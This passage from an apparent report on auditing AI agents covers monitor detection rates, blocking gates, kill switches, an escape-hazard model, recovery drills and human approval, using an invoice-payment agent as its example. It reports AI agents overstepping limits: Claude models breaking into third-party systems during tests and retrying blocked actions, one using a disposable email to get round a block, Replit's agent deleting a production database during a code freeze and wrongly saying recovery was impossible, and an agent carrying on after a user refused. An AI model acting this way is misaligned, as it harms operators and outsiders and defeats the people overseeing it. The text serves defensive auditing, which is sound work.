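A sceptic could object that no one can verify detection at all, because the company can count its alerts but not the improper actions it missed, so it can't know the total.

The objection is right about the company's own alert figures. Rechecking the alerts can't find the missed actions, because they didn't trigger any. For instance, Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. The comparison may show which mode caused less harm among flagged sessions, but not how much harm the systems missed.

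In a seeded test, the auditor plants the improper actions and so knows how many there are. This answers the objection for the kinds of misconduct on the auditor's list, but not for kinds nobody thought of.

A second review of calls that the monitor did not flag can find unexpected kinds of misconduct, but a random sample can easily miss misconduct that is rare. If the auditor checked 2,995 of the roughly 99,000 unflagged calls from September and found nothing improper, up to about 100 improper calls could still remain. The monitor missed two in the September example, and the auditor would have to check about 78 per cent of all the unflagged calls to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking every call in a small group where errors cost the most is more practical. The agent sent only 800 payments that month, and the auditor can compare all of them with the orders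 and the bank statement if the payment records are complete.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases two reviewers both missed. If one finds A cases, the other finds B, and C cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / C. This assumes that the reviewers are independent, so that a case one misses is no harder for the other to find. Anthropic's study with paid testers can be used to check that assumption because the true total, 1,053 commands, was known. The people caught 143 commands, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives a total of about 978, which implies that both missed about 35 commands, but both actually missed 110. The people did especially badly on the commands that the classifier missed, catching 6 of 116. Adding them to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

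A second reviewer therefore needs different evidence as well as a different employer. A reviewer who reads the same payment requests as the monitor will probably miss the same well-made forgery, but might catch it by telephoning the supplier.

Auditors can also learn from misconduct that comes to light only after weeks or months. When a supplier complains that a payment never arrived, the auditor can check whether the monitor flagged the problem at the time. Each case the monitor failed to flag adds to a minimum count of its misses and shows the auditor a kind of misconduct to plant in the next test. But this works only for harm that someone eventually notices. If the agent reads a confidential contract that it had no reason to open, probably nobody will complain.

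The objection therefore rules out a claim that the monitor detects 95 per cent of all improper behaviour. It still allows a claim that a particular version of the monitor flagged all 59 account changes the auditor planted in September, or that a check of all 800 payments found two the monitor had missed.

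## Stopping and blocking an agent

A monitor can flag a false account number within seconds, but the next payment will still go to the thief unless someone or something acts on the alert. The company with the invoice agent could block the change before the supplier register saves it, halt the run (the agent's work on one task from start to finish), or revoke the agent's access to the register and the bank. A vendor might call any of these a kill switch, but they act in different places and any one can fail while the others still work, so an auditor has to test them separately.

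### Blocking, halting and revoking

| | Blocking an action | Halting a run | Revoking access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One request that breaks a rule, such as an unapproved payment of 7,200 euros | An employee's order, a monitor's alert, or a limit on attempts, time or money | A stolen password, a failed halt, or repeated forbidden requests |
| Where it acts | Between the agent and its tools, or in the register or payment system | In the software that runs the agent | In the systems that issue and check passwords, keys and permissions |
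| Required speed | Before the action takes effect | Before the next harmful action | Before the next use of the credential |
| Typical failure | The agent has a route that no gate covers | A sub-agent keeps working | An old session or a copied key remains valid |

A request waits while a gate checks it, so a slow gate delays payments but doesn't let bad ones through. The more serious weakness is a route to the bank that no gate covers. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes some systems that check each tool call and others that check traffic leaving the network. The reasoning behind network checks is that most actions that change something need an outgoing request. If the invoice agent wrote its own program to reach the bank, a gate on its payment tool would miss the request, but a gate on the network could stop it. But the network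 gate might not have the approval records, so it may have to refuse every payment that doesn't come from the approved tool.

An agent can't be stopped for a problem before a check detects it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested a system that checks agents on supercomputers once a second. The median time to detection was about half a second because the attacks started midway between two checks. An attack that started at a random moment would also go undetected for half an interval on average, and for a whole interval at worst. If the invoice agent's monitor ran once an hour, the agent would make about 70 more calls on average before anyone could know about the problem.

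The halt also has to stop everything the agent has started. Suppose the agent passes foreign invoices to a sub-agent, a second agent that works on its behalf. Stopping the main program may leave the sub-agent running with its own login. The bank may also hold payments that the agent scheduled for the next morning, and these will go out even if every program has stopped.

Revoking access can limit the damage when a halt fails, because a sub-agent without a valid login can't pay anyone. But if the bank's system checks only whether a session has expired, a one-hour session that began at 9:00 may keep working after an administrator disables the account at 9:05. A copy of a key in a configuration file can also keep working if the administrator replaces only the original.

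A criterion for halting and revoking might read:

> Within 60 seconds of an authorised employee's stop order, the agent and all its sub-agents must stop sending requests, and the company must cancel every payment the bank has not yet executed. Within five minutes of a revocation order, every password, key and session the agent or its sub-agents hold must stop working.

To test this, the auditor should give the order while sub-agents are busy and payments are waiting at the bank, then check the bank's and the register's records for when the last request arrived. To test revocation, the auditor can open a session before access is revoked and try to use it afterwards. One success shows that the procedure can work, but supporting a 95 per cent success rate would take 59 successes in a row, by the calculation used for monitors. Running that many tests is practical on a test copy of the system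 but probably not on the live one.

### How much the blocking tests support

Nian and colleagues report one of the clearer blocking experiments. They examined the records of Aegis, a firewall that sits between the model's decision to call a tool and the software that carries out the call. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

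Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. The attacks covered seven categories, including unauthorised tool use and data theft. Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls, whereas a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

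The gate's perfect score on 48 attacks supports a blocking rate of at least about 94 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation already used for monitors (0.94⁴⁸ is about 0.05). If the attacks were spread evenly, each category had about seven, which supports a rate of only at least about 65 per cent for that category. Both figures assume that the attacks resemble a random sample of those the gate will meet, and a curated set does not justify that assumption. Nian and colleagues claim only that checks before execution are practical, not that one such layer makes agents safe.

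Other experiments show the downside of blocking more. *Parallax* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and sends malicious tool calls straight to the gate. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* also covers Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with patterns from its past runs. A dash in the table means the sample size is missing.

| Gate | Attacks stopped | Blocking rate supported at 95% confidence | Legitimate work wrongly stopped |
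|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 94% | 1.2% of 500 calls |
| Parallax, default setting | 277 of 280 | 97% | None of 50 cases |
| Parallax, strictest setting | 280 of 280 | 99% | 36% of 50 cases |
| Agent-Sentry | 94.3% | — | 4.9% of runs |

The three attacks that passed Parallax's default setting depended on judgement. In one, the gate's evaluator treated deleting a temporary file as low-risk, and in another it let data go to an address that looked like a validation service. The strictest setting stopped these attacks but also refused more than a third of the legitimate cases. A company that had to pay its suppliers on time would soon switch such a gate off or route payments around it. The default setting made no errors on 50 legitimate cases, but that result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 6 per cent.

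An auditor should therefore test the gate at the setting the company uses and report both error rates together. A gate with Aegis's false-alarm rate would block or hold about 1,200 of the invoice agent's proper calls each month. The harmless calls in the experiment were simple, such as file reads and database queries, so the rate for payments could be quite different.

### When the agent tries again

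An agent can keep running after one of its actions is blocked. Anthropic examined three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found that Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have denied 66 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of an internal research model's. In a limited number of reruns that continued from a denied action, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. A gate that stops 94 per cent of forbidden requests gives less protection against an agent that makes ten such requests than against one that gives up after the first.

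Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to calculate how this risk builds up. The model treats a run as a series of attempts, up to a limit of K. Each attempt can end the run in one of four ways:

- The agent completes the task within its authorised scope, with probability s.
- It stops safely, with probability g, by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person and doing nothing further.
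- An out-of-scope action takes effect, with probability e. Bouke calls this an escape.
- A monitor terminates the run, with probability d.

Otherwise the run continues. A blocked attempt doesn't end it. These probabilities are called hazards because they apply only if the run has lasted that long, and they compete because a run that ends in one way can't end in another. The hazard of escape has two parts:

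e = a × b.

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt through. A good gate lowers b, while the model's training and instructions mainly affect a and g. An agent may be more likely to make an out-of-scope attempt when it can see a way to succeed, so this split doesn't cleanly divide blame between the agent and its environment.

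Let h = s + g + e + d be the total chance that an attempt ends the run. If these chances stay constant, the run is still going before attempt t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1). Multiplying this by e and adding up the results for K attempts gives the cumulative chance of escape:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

With no limit on attempts, the chance approaches e/h. If the company will tolerate a chance of at most ε, and ε is smaller than e/h, the largest permitted number of attempts is

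K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Suppose the invoice agent is trying to pay an invoice for which it can't find a matching order. On each attempt there is a 2 per cent chance that it tries something outside its scope (a = 0.02), and the company's systems let through one such attempt in ten (b = 0.10). The chance of completing the task is 0.10 and the chance of stopping safely is 0.05. No monitor can end the run. Then e = 0.002 and h = 0.152, and for a tolerance of 1 per cent

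K_max = ln(0.24) / ln(0.848) = 8.66, which rounds down to 8.

The chance of escape is 0.96 per cent with eight attempts and 1.02 per cent with nine. The company could have the software end the run after the eighth attempt and pass the invoice to an employee. The next table shows how the result depends on the other controls.

| Case | Chance of escape with unlimited attempts | Most attempts allowed for a 1% tolerance |
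|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.3% | 8 |
| The gate lets through half as many (b = 0.05) | 0.7% | No limit needed |
| The agent never stops safely (g = 0) | 2.0% | 6 |
| The task is impossible within scope (s = 0) | 3.8% | 5 |
| The task is impossible and the agent never stops safely | 100% | 5 |

Impossible tasks deserve an auditor's attention because a company may assign one without knowing it. For example, an agent can't properly pay an invoice from a supplier that no longer exists, however often it tries. If the agent also has no way to give up, only the limit on attempts prevents it from eventually escaping.

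A tolerance of 1 per cent per run may also be much too high. If all 800 invoices in a month carried the risk in the example, the company could expect seven or eight escapes. For a rule that the agent may never break, the company would need a far lower b, and in practice it would need to give the agent credentials that can't perform the action.

The formulas for F(K) and K_max assume that the hazards stay constant, which may not be true of real agents. An agent might try only proper routes at first and turn to forbidden ones when those fail, so that a rises with each attempt. It might also behave differently if it knows how many attempts remain. Bouke's more general formula adds up the hazard at each attempt and can handle such changes, but someone has to measure those hazards first, and figures measured with a limit of eight attempts may not hold with a limit of 50. Even if the hazards vary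 between attempts, an auditor can safely use the result that allowing more attempts never lowers the chance of escape, as long as the hazards don't depend on the limit.

### What published evaluations record

To use the model, an auditor needs separate figures for a and b. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that only 11 fully separated blocked attempts from successful ones. Another 12 did so partly, and 79 did not. None published everything needed to estimate the whole model. Many also omitted the other ways a run can end, and only 26 counted safe stopping as a separate outcome.

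The counts are approximate. A second reader checked a sample and agreed with the first on about three-quarters of the judgements of this kind. Evaluations that didn't mention the distinction were counted as not making it, and the search was not exhaustive. But even if every evaluation that partly made the distinction were counted as fully making it, more than three-quarters would still not distinguish a from b.

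Two evaluations in the review show why the distinction matters. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In the other, a model attempted them in 92 per cent of runs (23 of 25) and succeeded in 12 per cent (three). The model in the second evaluation attempted prohibited actions slightly more often but was usually blocked, so someone who saw only the success rates might wrongly conclude that it was much better behaved.

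A vendor's report of "no violations" could therefore mean that the agent never tries anything forbidden or that the test environment blocks everything. In the second case, the result won't carry over if the company gives the same agent weaker gates. The reverse error is also possible, because a high violation rate in an open environment may be poor evidence of what an agent can do when its credentials don't let it change an account number.

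The auditor can get better figures from the company's own systems if the gate records its refusals. Suppose the gate refused 45 out-of-scope requests over 2,500 attempts, and the bank's and the register's records show five more that went through. Then a is 50/2,500, or 0.02, and b is 5/50, or 0.10, as in the example. But five out of 50 is also compatible with a b of about 0.22, and at that value the chance of escape would stay below 1 per cent for only two attempts. The auditor can narrow the range for b with seeded requests, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. Seeded requests don't help to estimate a, because the auditor, not the agent, decides to make them.

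Bouke proposes that logs record the number of each attempt, what happened, whether an out-of-scope action took effect, whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software carried out that request. Evaluations would also have to define what counts as an attempt, since those in the review used 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute of running time.

### An abort command that didn't work

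An incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a log needs to record an agent's attempts to stop. In January 2026 the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

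Bouke quotes Anthropic's explanation that the agent used an abort command, which failed because of a misconfiguration, and then "attempted to give up seven more times". In the terms of the model, the agent had some tendency to stop, but its chance of stopping safely was zero because the software didn't carry out the request. A log that recorded only how the run ended would make this agent look like one that never tried to stop. In a separate review of 22 incidents, Bouke found no other report that stated whether the agent had a way to stop.

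Anthropic missed the case in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it in August. It has made only a preliminary assessment, so it is too early to be sure what would have prevented the break-in. A working abort command probably would have prevented it. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environment from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents it describes.

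An auditor should also test whether the invoice agent can stop itself, since checking that an employee can stop it doesn't show this. The auditor could give the agent an invoice that it can't properly pay and see whether it hands the problem to an employee. Because the agent may not issue a stop command during this test, the auditor should also send the command directly, in the form the agent would use, and check that the run ends.

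### Stopping rules in algorithmic trading

Financial firms that trade by computer have had such legal duties for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets requirements for all three ways of stopping a system. According to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, the current text of the regulation's kill switch rule has applied since 3 January 2018.

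To block orders, firms must have limits on price, value and volume, and on the number of messages they send. Much like Bouke's limit on attempts, another rule requires the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it on again. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, with a check by its risk managers and authorisation by a designated person.

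A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty algorithm without stopping everything. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event. Shutting down an algorithm must not create disorderly trading, which is a more concrete version of the "safe state" in the AI Act.

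Firms must restrict and monitor the people who have critical access rights to their systems. A firm that lets clients trade directly through its connection must be able to cut them off.

The regulation also requires firms to carry out yearly checks in which they assess their systems, test their shutdown arrangements, and run stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If a firm has internal auditors, they audit the resulting report. An external auditor of AI agents could use the same tests, but the regulation offers no precedent for an outsider judging whether the kill switch works.

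The US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers and dealers with access to a market. The SEC, the US securities regulator, says the controls must block prohibited orders before they enter the market and, with limited exceptions, must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adds that the broker must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year and document the review, and that the chief executive must certify compliance. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

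### Knight Capital

The US rule was already law when the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order system on 1 August 2012. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a known coding defect kept the system from recognising when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

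Knight traded more than 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars in unwanted positions, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The losses averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

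According to MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013), the charges included that Knight ignored error messages. Even a monitor that detected every error would have been of little use to a firm that didn't act on its alerts. An automatic limit on repeated executions, like the one the EU now requires, would probably have helped more, since it doesn't depend on anyone reading a message.

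Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case brought under the market access rule. The SEC (2013) faulted both the firm's missing safeguards and its reviews of whether its controls worked, which were inadequate even though the law required them. The type of test also matters, because a stress test at twice the usual peak might not reproduce a fault that turned each customer order into nearly 19,000 orders on average. The auditor of the invoice agent should therefore simulate a busy month and also a fault, such as an agent that keeps paying the same invoice.

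A kill switch would have let Knight cancel unexecuted orders and prevent further trades, but not reverse trades already made. Similarly, the invoice company can cancel a payment that is still waiting at the bank, but it needs the supplier's or the bank's help to recover money that has already left.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading orders have a standard form, with a price and a quantity, and reach the market through a limited number of connections, so a firm can express many of its limits as numbers and apply them at every connection. An agent that writes emails or software can cause harm in far more ways, and no single number separates proper emails from improper ones.

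An agent may also look for another way to place an order when it reaches a limit, which a conventional trading program doesn't do. In one incident that Anthropic studied, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register an account and failed to obtain one that required a phone number. It then found a disposable email service that the site hadn't blocked. A test that tries each known route once would not reveal how an agent responds when those routes are closed. The auditor should therefore also let the agent continue after a block, in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and see what it tries next.

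Yearly reviews also fit agents less well than trading algorithms. The trading rules require tests before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, so they depend on someone noticing the update. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise the EU AI Act for similarly assuming that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable. An agent can start using a new tool or start a new sub-agent without anyone at the company changing its software, and last year's stop test would not have covered that addition.

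The comparison works better for the invoice agent than for most agents because payments, like trades, have amounts and pass through a few systems that keep their own records. The company could adopt the trading rules' value limits, automatic shutdown after repeated executions and yearly stop tests with little change. But these controls cover only payments. The agent also reads contracts and writes to suppliers, and the controls would not stop an email promising to pay an invoice early or accept a higher price.

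## Recovering from an agent's actions

Suppose an employee stops the invoice agent at 10:05, after a block has failed and the agent has overwritten a supplier's account number, paid an invoice twice and emailed another supplier's bank details to a stranger. Stopping the agent doesn't repair any of this. Recovery also requires restoring the affected systems, undoing or compensating for effects elsewhere, and returning the agent to service safely. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines the goal as a safe state in which the original harm has been repaired as far as possible, so some harm may remain even after a successful recovery.

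### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) compares its own classes of agent actions to the saga pattern in databases, in which each step of a long transaction has another step that can counteract it.

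| Action | Class | Recovery | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft entry in the ledger | Reversible | Restore the earlier version | Nobody saved the earlier version |
| Pay an invoice twice | Compensable | Recall the payment, or have the supplier deduct it from the next invoice | The recipient refuses or has disappeared |
| Email bank details to a stranger | Irreversible | Warn the supplier | The stranger has already read them |

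*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever carries out the recovery must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A draft entry usually meets all three, but the email fails the third, however good the company's backups are.

Payments are harder to classify. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a human or an outside process, and a payment that has to be recalled through the bank would probably belong there. But a duplicate payment to a supplier the company has used for ten years is easy to correct. The company could therefore treat payments to established accounts as compensable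 and the first payment to any new account as irreversible.

An auditor shouldn't accept such labels without the reasons for them. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. These ratings matched the original labels for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might observe an action and who could carry out the recovery. The comparison doesn't measure the accuracy of either set of labels, but it shows that a class name alone doesn't give auditors a criterion they can check.

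### Turning recovery into criteria

Database engineers already judge recovery against two limits. The recovery-time objective is the longest time that restoration may take, and the recovery-point objective is the most data, measured in time, that the company may lose. If a company makes a backup every midnight and an agent destroys the ledger at 11 p.m., the backup lacks 23 hours of entries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found 27 that dealt with rollback, but none reported how often recovery succeeded, how much data it lost or what it cost.

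For the invoice agent, the criteria might read:

> The company must keep a list of every type of action the agent can take, with its class, its recovery step and the person responsible. Staff must restore the supplier register and the ledger within four hours of discovering an improper change. The restored records may be missing no more than 15 minutes of legitimate entries, including entries made after the improper change. The company must be able to restore data from any time in the previous 90 days. It must request the return of a wrong payment within one working day. The agent may restart only after an employee has matched the ledger to the bank's records, cancelled all outstanding approvals and confirmed that the cause has been fixed.

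The limit is 90 days because a supplier may not notice a diverted payment for weeks. The company controls when it requests a refund but not when the money arrives, so the criterion covers only the request.

The restart condition prevents the agent from paying invoices twice. If the company restores the ledger from the previous midnight, it may be missing up to a day's payments (about 27) that the bank has already made. The agent would see those invoices listed as unpaid and could pay them again. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a double payment of this general kind in an attack on LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. This can happen even if the restored checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) is undamaged, because restoring the agent does not undo its actions in outside systems.

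### Drills and restored backups

A written recovery plan is evidence of design effectiveness. It can show that the company intends to make backups and has chosen someone to restore them, but not that the backup file opens or that the person on duty at the weekend has the password. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that rollback be a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to go back to an earlier version.

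*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) compared the documentation of 38 agent systems, mostly coding tools, with public reports of their use. Each of seven recovery mechanisms, such as resuming from a checkpoint or undoing changes, appeared in the documentation of at least 34 systems. But of 128 reports of someone using such a mechanism in a real run, only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. These figures show that documented mechanisms can fail in use, but not how often, because most of the reports were complaints on the software site GitHub, where people seldom write about an undo that worked.

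An auditor can test whether a company can recover from an agent's actions by running a drill on an isolated copy of the company's systems. One manager knows the date, but the staff who will do the work don't, so they can't make a fresh backup the night before. The auditor changes several account numbers in the register, has a sub-agent change another, and then lets an employee make a correct change. The staff then have to restore the register from an ordinary backup. The auditor times them, compares the restored register with a list of the correct entries, and checks whether the agent can restart before anyone has matched the ledger to the bank's records.

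The sub-agent and the later change are included because both have caused real failures. Hapuarachchi cites a user of the coding agent Kilo Code who found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a whole file erased a colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had edited the file after the agent. A method that merged the two versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

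Recovery drills take too long to repeat as many times as the tests of monitors, and three successes in a row show only that the success rate is at least about 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The auditor should therefore report the result and duration of each drill instead of claiming that recovery works 95 per cent of the time. Individual backup files are quicker to restore, so the auditor can restore many of them, chosen at random from the 90 days, and check that each one opens and is complete.

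### The database deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live production database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden changes. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent had deleted production data and calling this unacceptable.

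Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* attributes the record counts to the agent's own admission, which may be wrong, so an auditor would want to check them against a backup.

Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Neither SaaStr's account nor Masad's public response gives a restoration time. LatestLY reproduces a complaint about the deletion and the post about the rollback, both dated 18 July, while The Register dates the rollback post 19 July. Lemkin therefore probably recovered the data within a day or two of discovering the problem, but the posts don't show when the database was complete again.

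The accounts also differ on what went wrong. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. This conflicts with SaaStr's account and Masad's confirmation of the deletion, unless Lemkin meant only that the deletion wasn't permanent. The Stack reported Masad as saying that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, but SaaStr lists one-click restore among the improvements Replit made afterwards. According to NDTV, Masad promised a post-mortem to establish exactly what had happened.

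Lemkin nearly gave up on recoverable data because he relied on the agent for information about recovery. In a recovery drill, staff should therefore work from the company's own instructions, without the agent's help.

An auditor could test the recovery periods given in Replit's current documentation. By default, users can restore a production database to any second in the previous seven days, and some plans extend this to 28 days. Even the longer period would fail the invoice company's 90-day criterion. Rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints restores the code and the development database but never the production database, so an employee who tested only this rollback would not learn whether live data could be recovered.

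### The AWS outage of December 2025

The second case involves AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter and reports that engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system used by customers was then interrupted for 13 hours.

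Amazon's statement confirms that one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted in one of 39 regions. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon says its computing, storage and database services were unaffected, and it mentions no loss of customer data. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) overstate the event in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* when they describe a 13-hour regional outage, because only one service in the region went down.

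Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the cause. Amazon blames user error, and an AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Both accounts can be true, because an agent with excessive permissions can choose a destructive action and carry it out. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems. It denies that a second incident reported by the newspaper affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

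An auditor with access to the service's monitoring records and Amazon's internal post-mortem could probably determine how long restoration took. The criterion would first have to define when restoration starts and ends, for example from the first failed customer request until requests succeed again. "Brief" can't be tested, and the lack of customer inquiries, which Amazon also mentions, doesn't show how long the service was down.

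### When rollback is impossible

Gardhouse and Oueslati object that agents may place orders or execute transactions that nobody can undo, and that there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. If so, a legal duty to recover from an agent's actions would often be impossible to meet. Waghmare and Sufi's data suggest that the problem is common. They labelled as irreversible 115 of the 203 tools they considered able to change something (57 per cent), although this is a share of tools, not of the actions agents take.

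The usual reply is that the company must control irreversible actions before they happen. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect external systems, and Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy that never lets an agent take an irreversible action on its own. For the invoice agent, the company could require approval for the first payment to a new account and block emails containing bank details. The auditor would check that every irreversible action on the company's list has one of these controls, and then test each control.

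This seems right in principle, but it can require many approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of an agent doing 1,209 ordinary benchmark tasks, and the rules would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22 per cent. At that rate the invoice agent would need about 22,000 approvals a month. Its work differs from the benchmark tasks, but a company facing anything like that number would do better to remove permissions the agent doesn't need.

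The reply also depends on correct labels, since an action wrongly listed as reversible goes ahead without approval. Waghmare and Sufi found that their own list wrongly labelled saving a set of changes in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, as restorable. When a merge of two versions was in progress, the documented undo command restored the files but lost the record of the merge. An auditor should therefore test the recovery step for a sample of the listed actions, under both ordinary and difficult conditions.

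Even when an employee must approve an agent's action in advance, the company needs a way to respond afterwards, because employees can approve mistakes. If an agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the company can still warn the supplier the same day, and an auditor can check when it did so.

### Damage in a third party's systems

The invoice company's auditor can inspect its register, ledger and backups, but usually has no right to inspect a supplier's systems or a stranger's mailbox. If the stranger writes that he has deleted the email, the auditor can confirm that he wrote this but not that he deleted every copy. A refund is easier to verify because it appears on the bank statement. But the statement won't show whether the supplier corrected its own ledger or had already delivered a second batch of goods because of the duplicate payment.

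The same problem arises when a supplier runs the systems that need restoring. Cost Explorer customers could see that the service was back, but not what Kiro had deleted or whether AWS had restored all of it. A company that rents its invoice agent may also depend on the vendor for backups, and the auditor could include the vendor in a drill only if the contract allowed it.

The auditor can ask the third party for written confirmation, which is stronger evidence if the third party has a reason to report remaining damage, as an unpaid supplier does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, recommends that a recovery claim specify what was repaired and tested, what remains inaccessible, and what uncertainty prevents a broader guarantee. For the invoice agent, the auditor could report that the company restored all the account numbers within four hours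 and recovered the duplicate payment, but that nobody could establish whether copies of the emailed bank details still exist.

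## Human authority over an agent's decisions

A company cannot undo some of an agent's actions, such as an email to a stranger or a payment to a thief who has vanished, so it relies on an employee to refuse them beforehand. The employee has formal authority if the company's rules and software let her refuse. She has effective authority only if she also has the information, time, competence and standing to refuse, and if her refusal takes effect. An auditor can confirm formal authority by checking that the software has a "refuse" button. Effective authority is harder to verify because it depends on what the employee knows and does.

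### What effective authority requires

Suppose the agent asks an employee to approve a 7,200-euro invoice from a supplier whose account number changed yesterday. She lacks information if the request shows only the supplier's name and the amount. She lacks time if 80 other requests are waiting. She lacks competence if nobody has taught her what a forged invoice looks like, and she lacks the authority to refuse if her manager has to agree to every refusal. Her refusal has no effect if the agent then pays the invoice in two parts.

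*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight that rests on similar conditions. Under this framework, people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. The paper adds that an organisation has to assign the role, train people for it and give them time. The EU AI Act imposes much the same conditions by requiring competent overseers with authority, but it sets no test for them.

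These conditions often fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, for example by showing a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and saw the agent continue with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

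### Approval, supervision and review

People can exercise authority before an action, during a run or afterwards.

| | Approval before each action | Supervision during a run | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can catch | A single wrong action, such as a payment to an unknown account | A developing pattern, such as repeated payments of one invoice | A pattern across many runs, or harm that a supplier reports later |
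| Can easily miss | Harm that results from several steps which each look proper | Actions that take effect before the person can react | Anything that left no record and that nobody reported |
| Can prevent the harm | Yes | Only what has not yet happened | No, but it can prevent a repetition |

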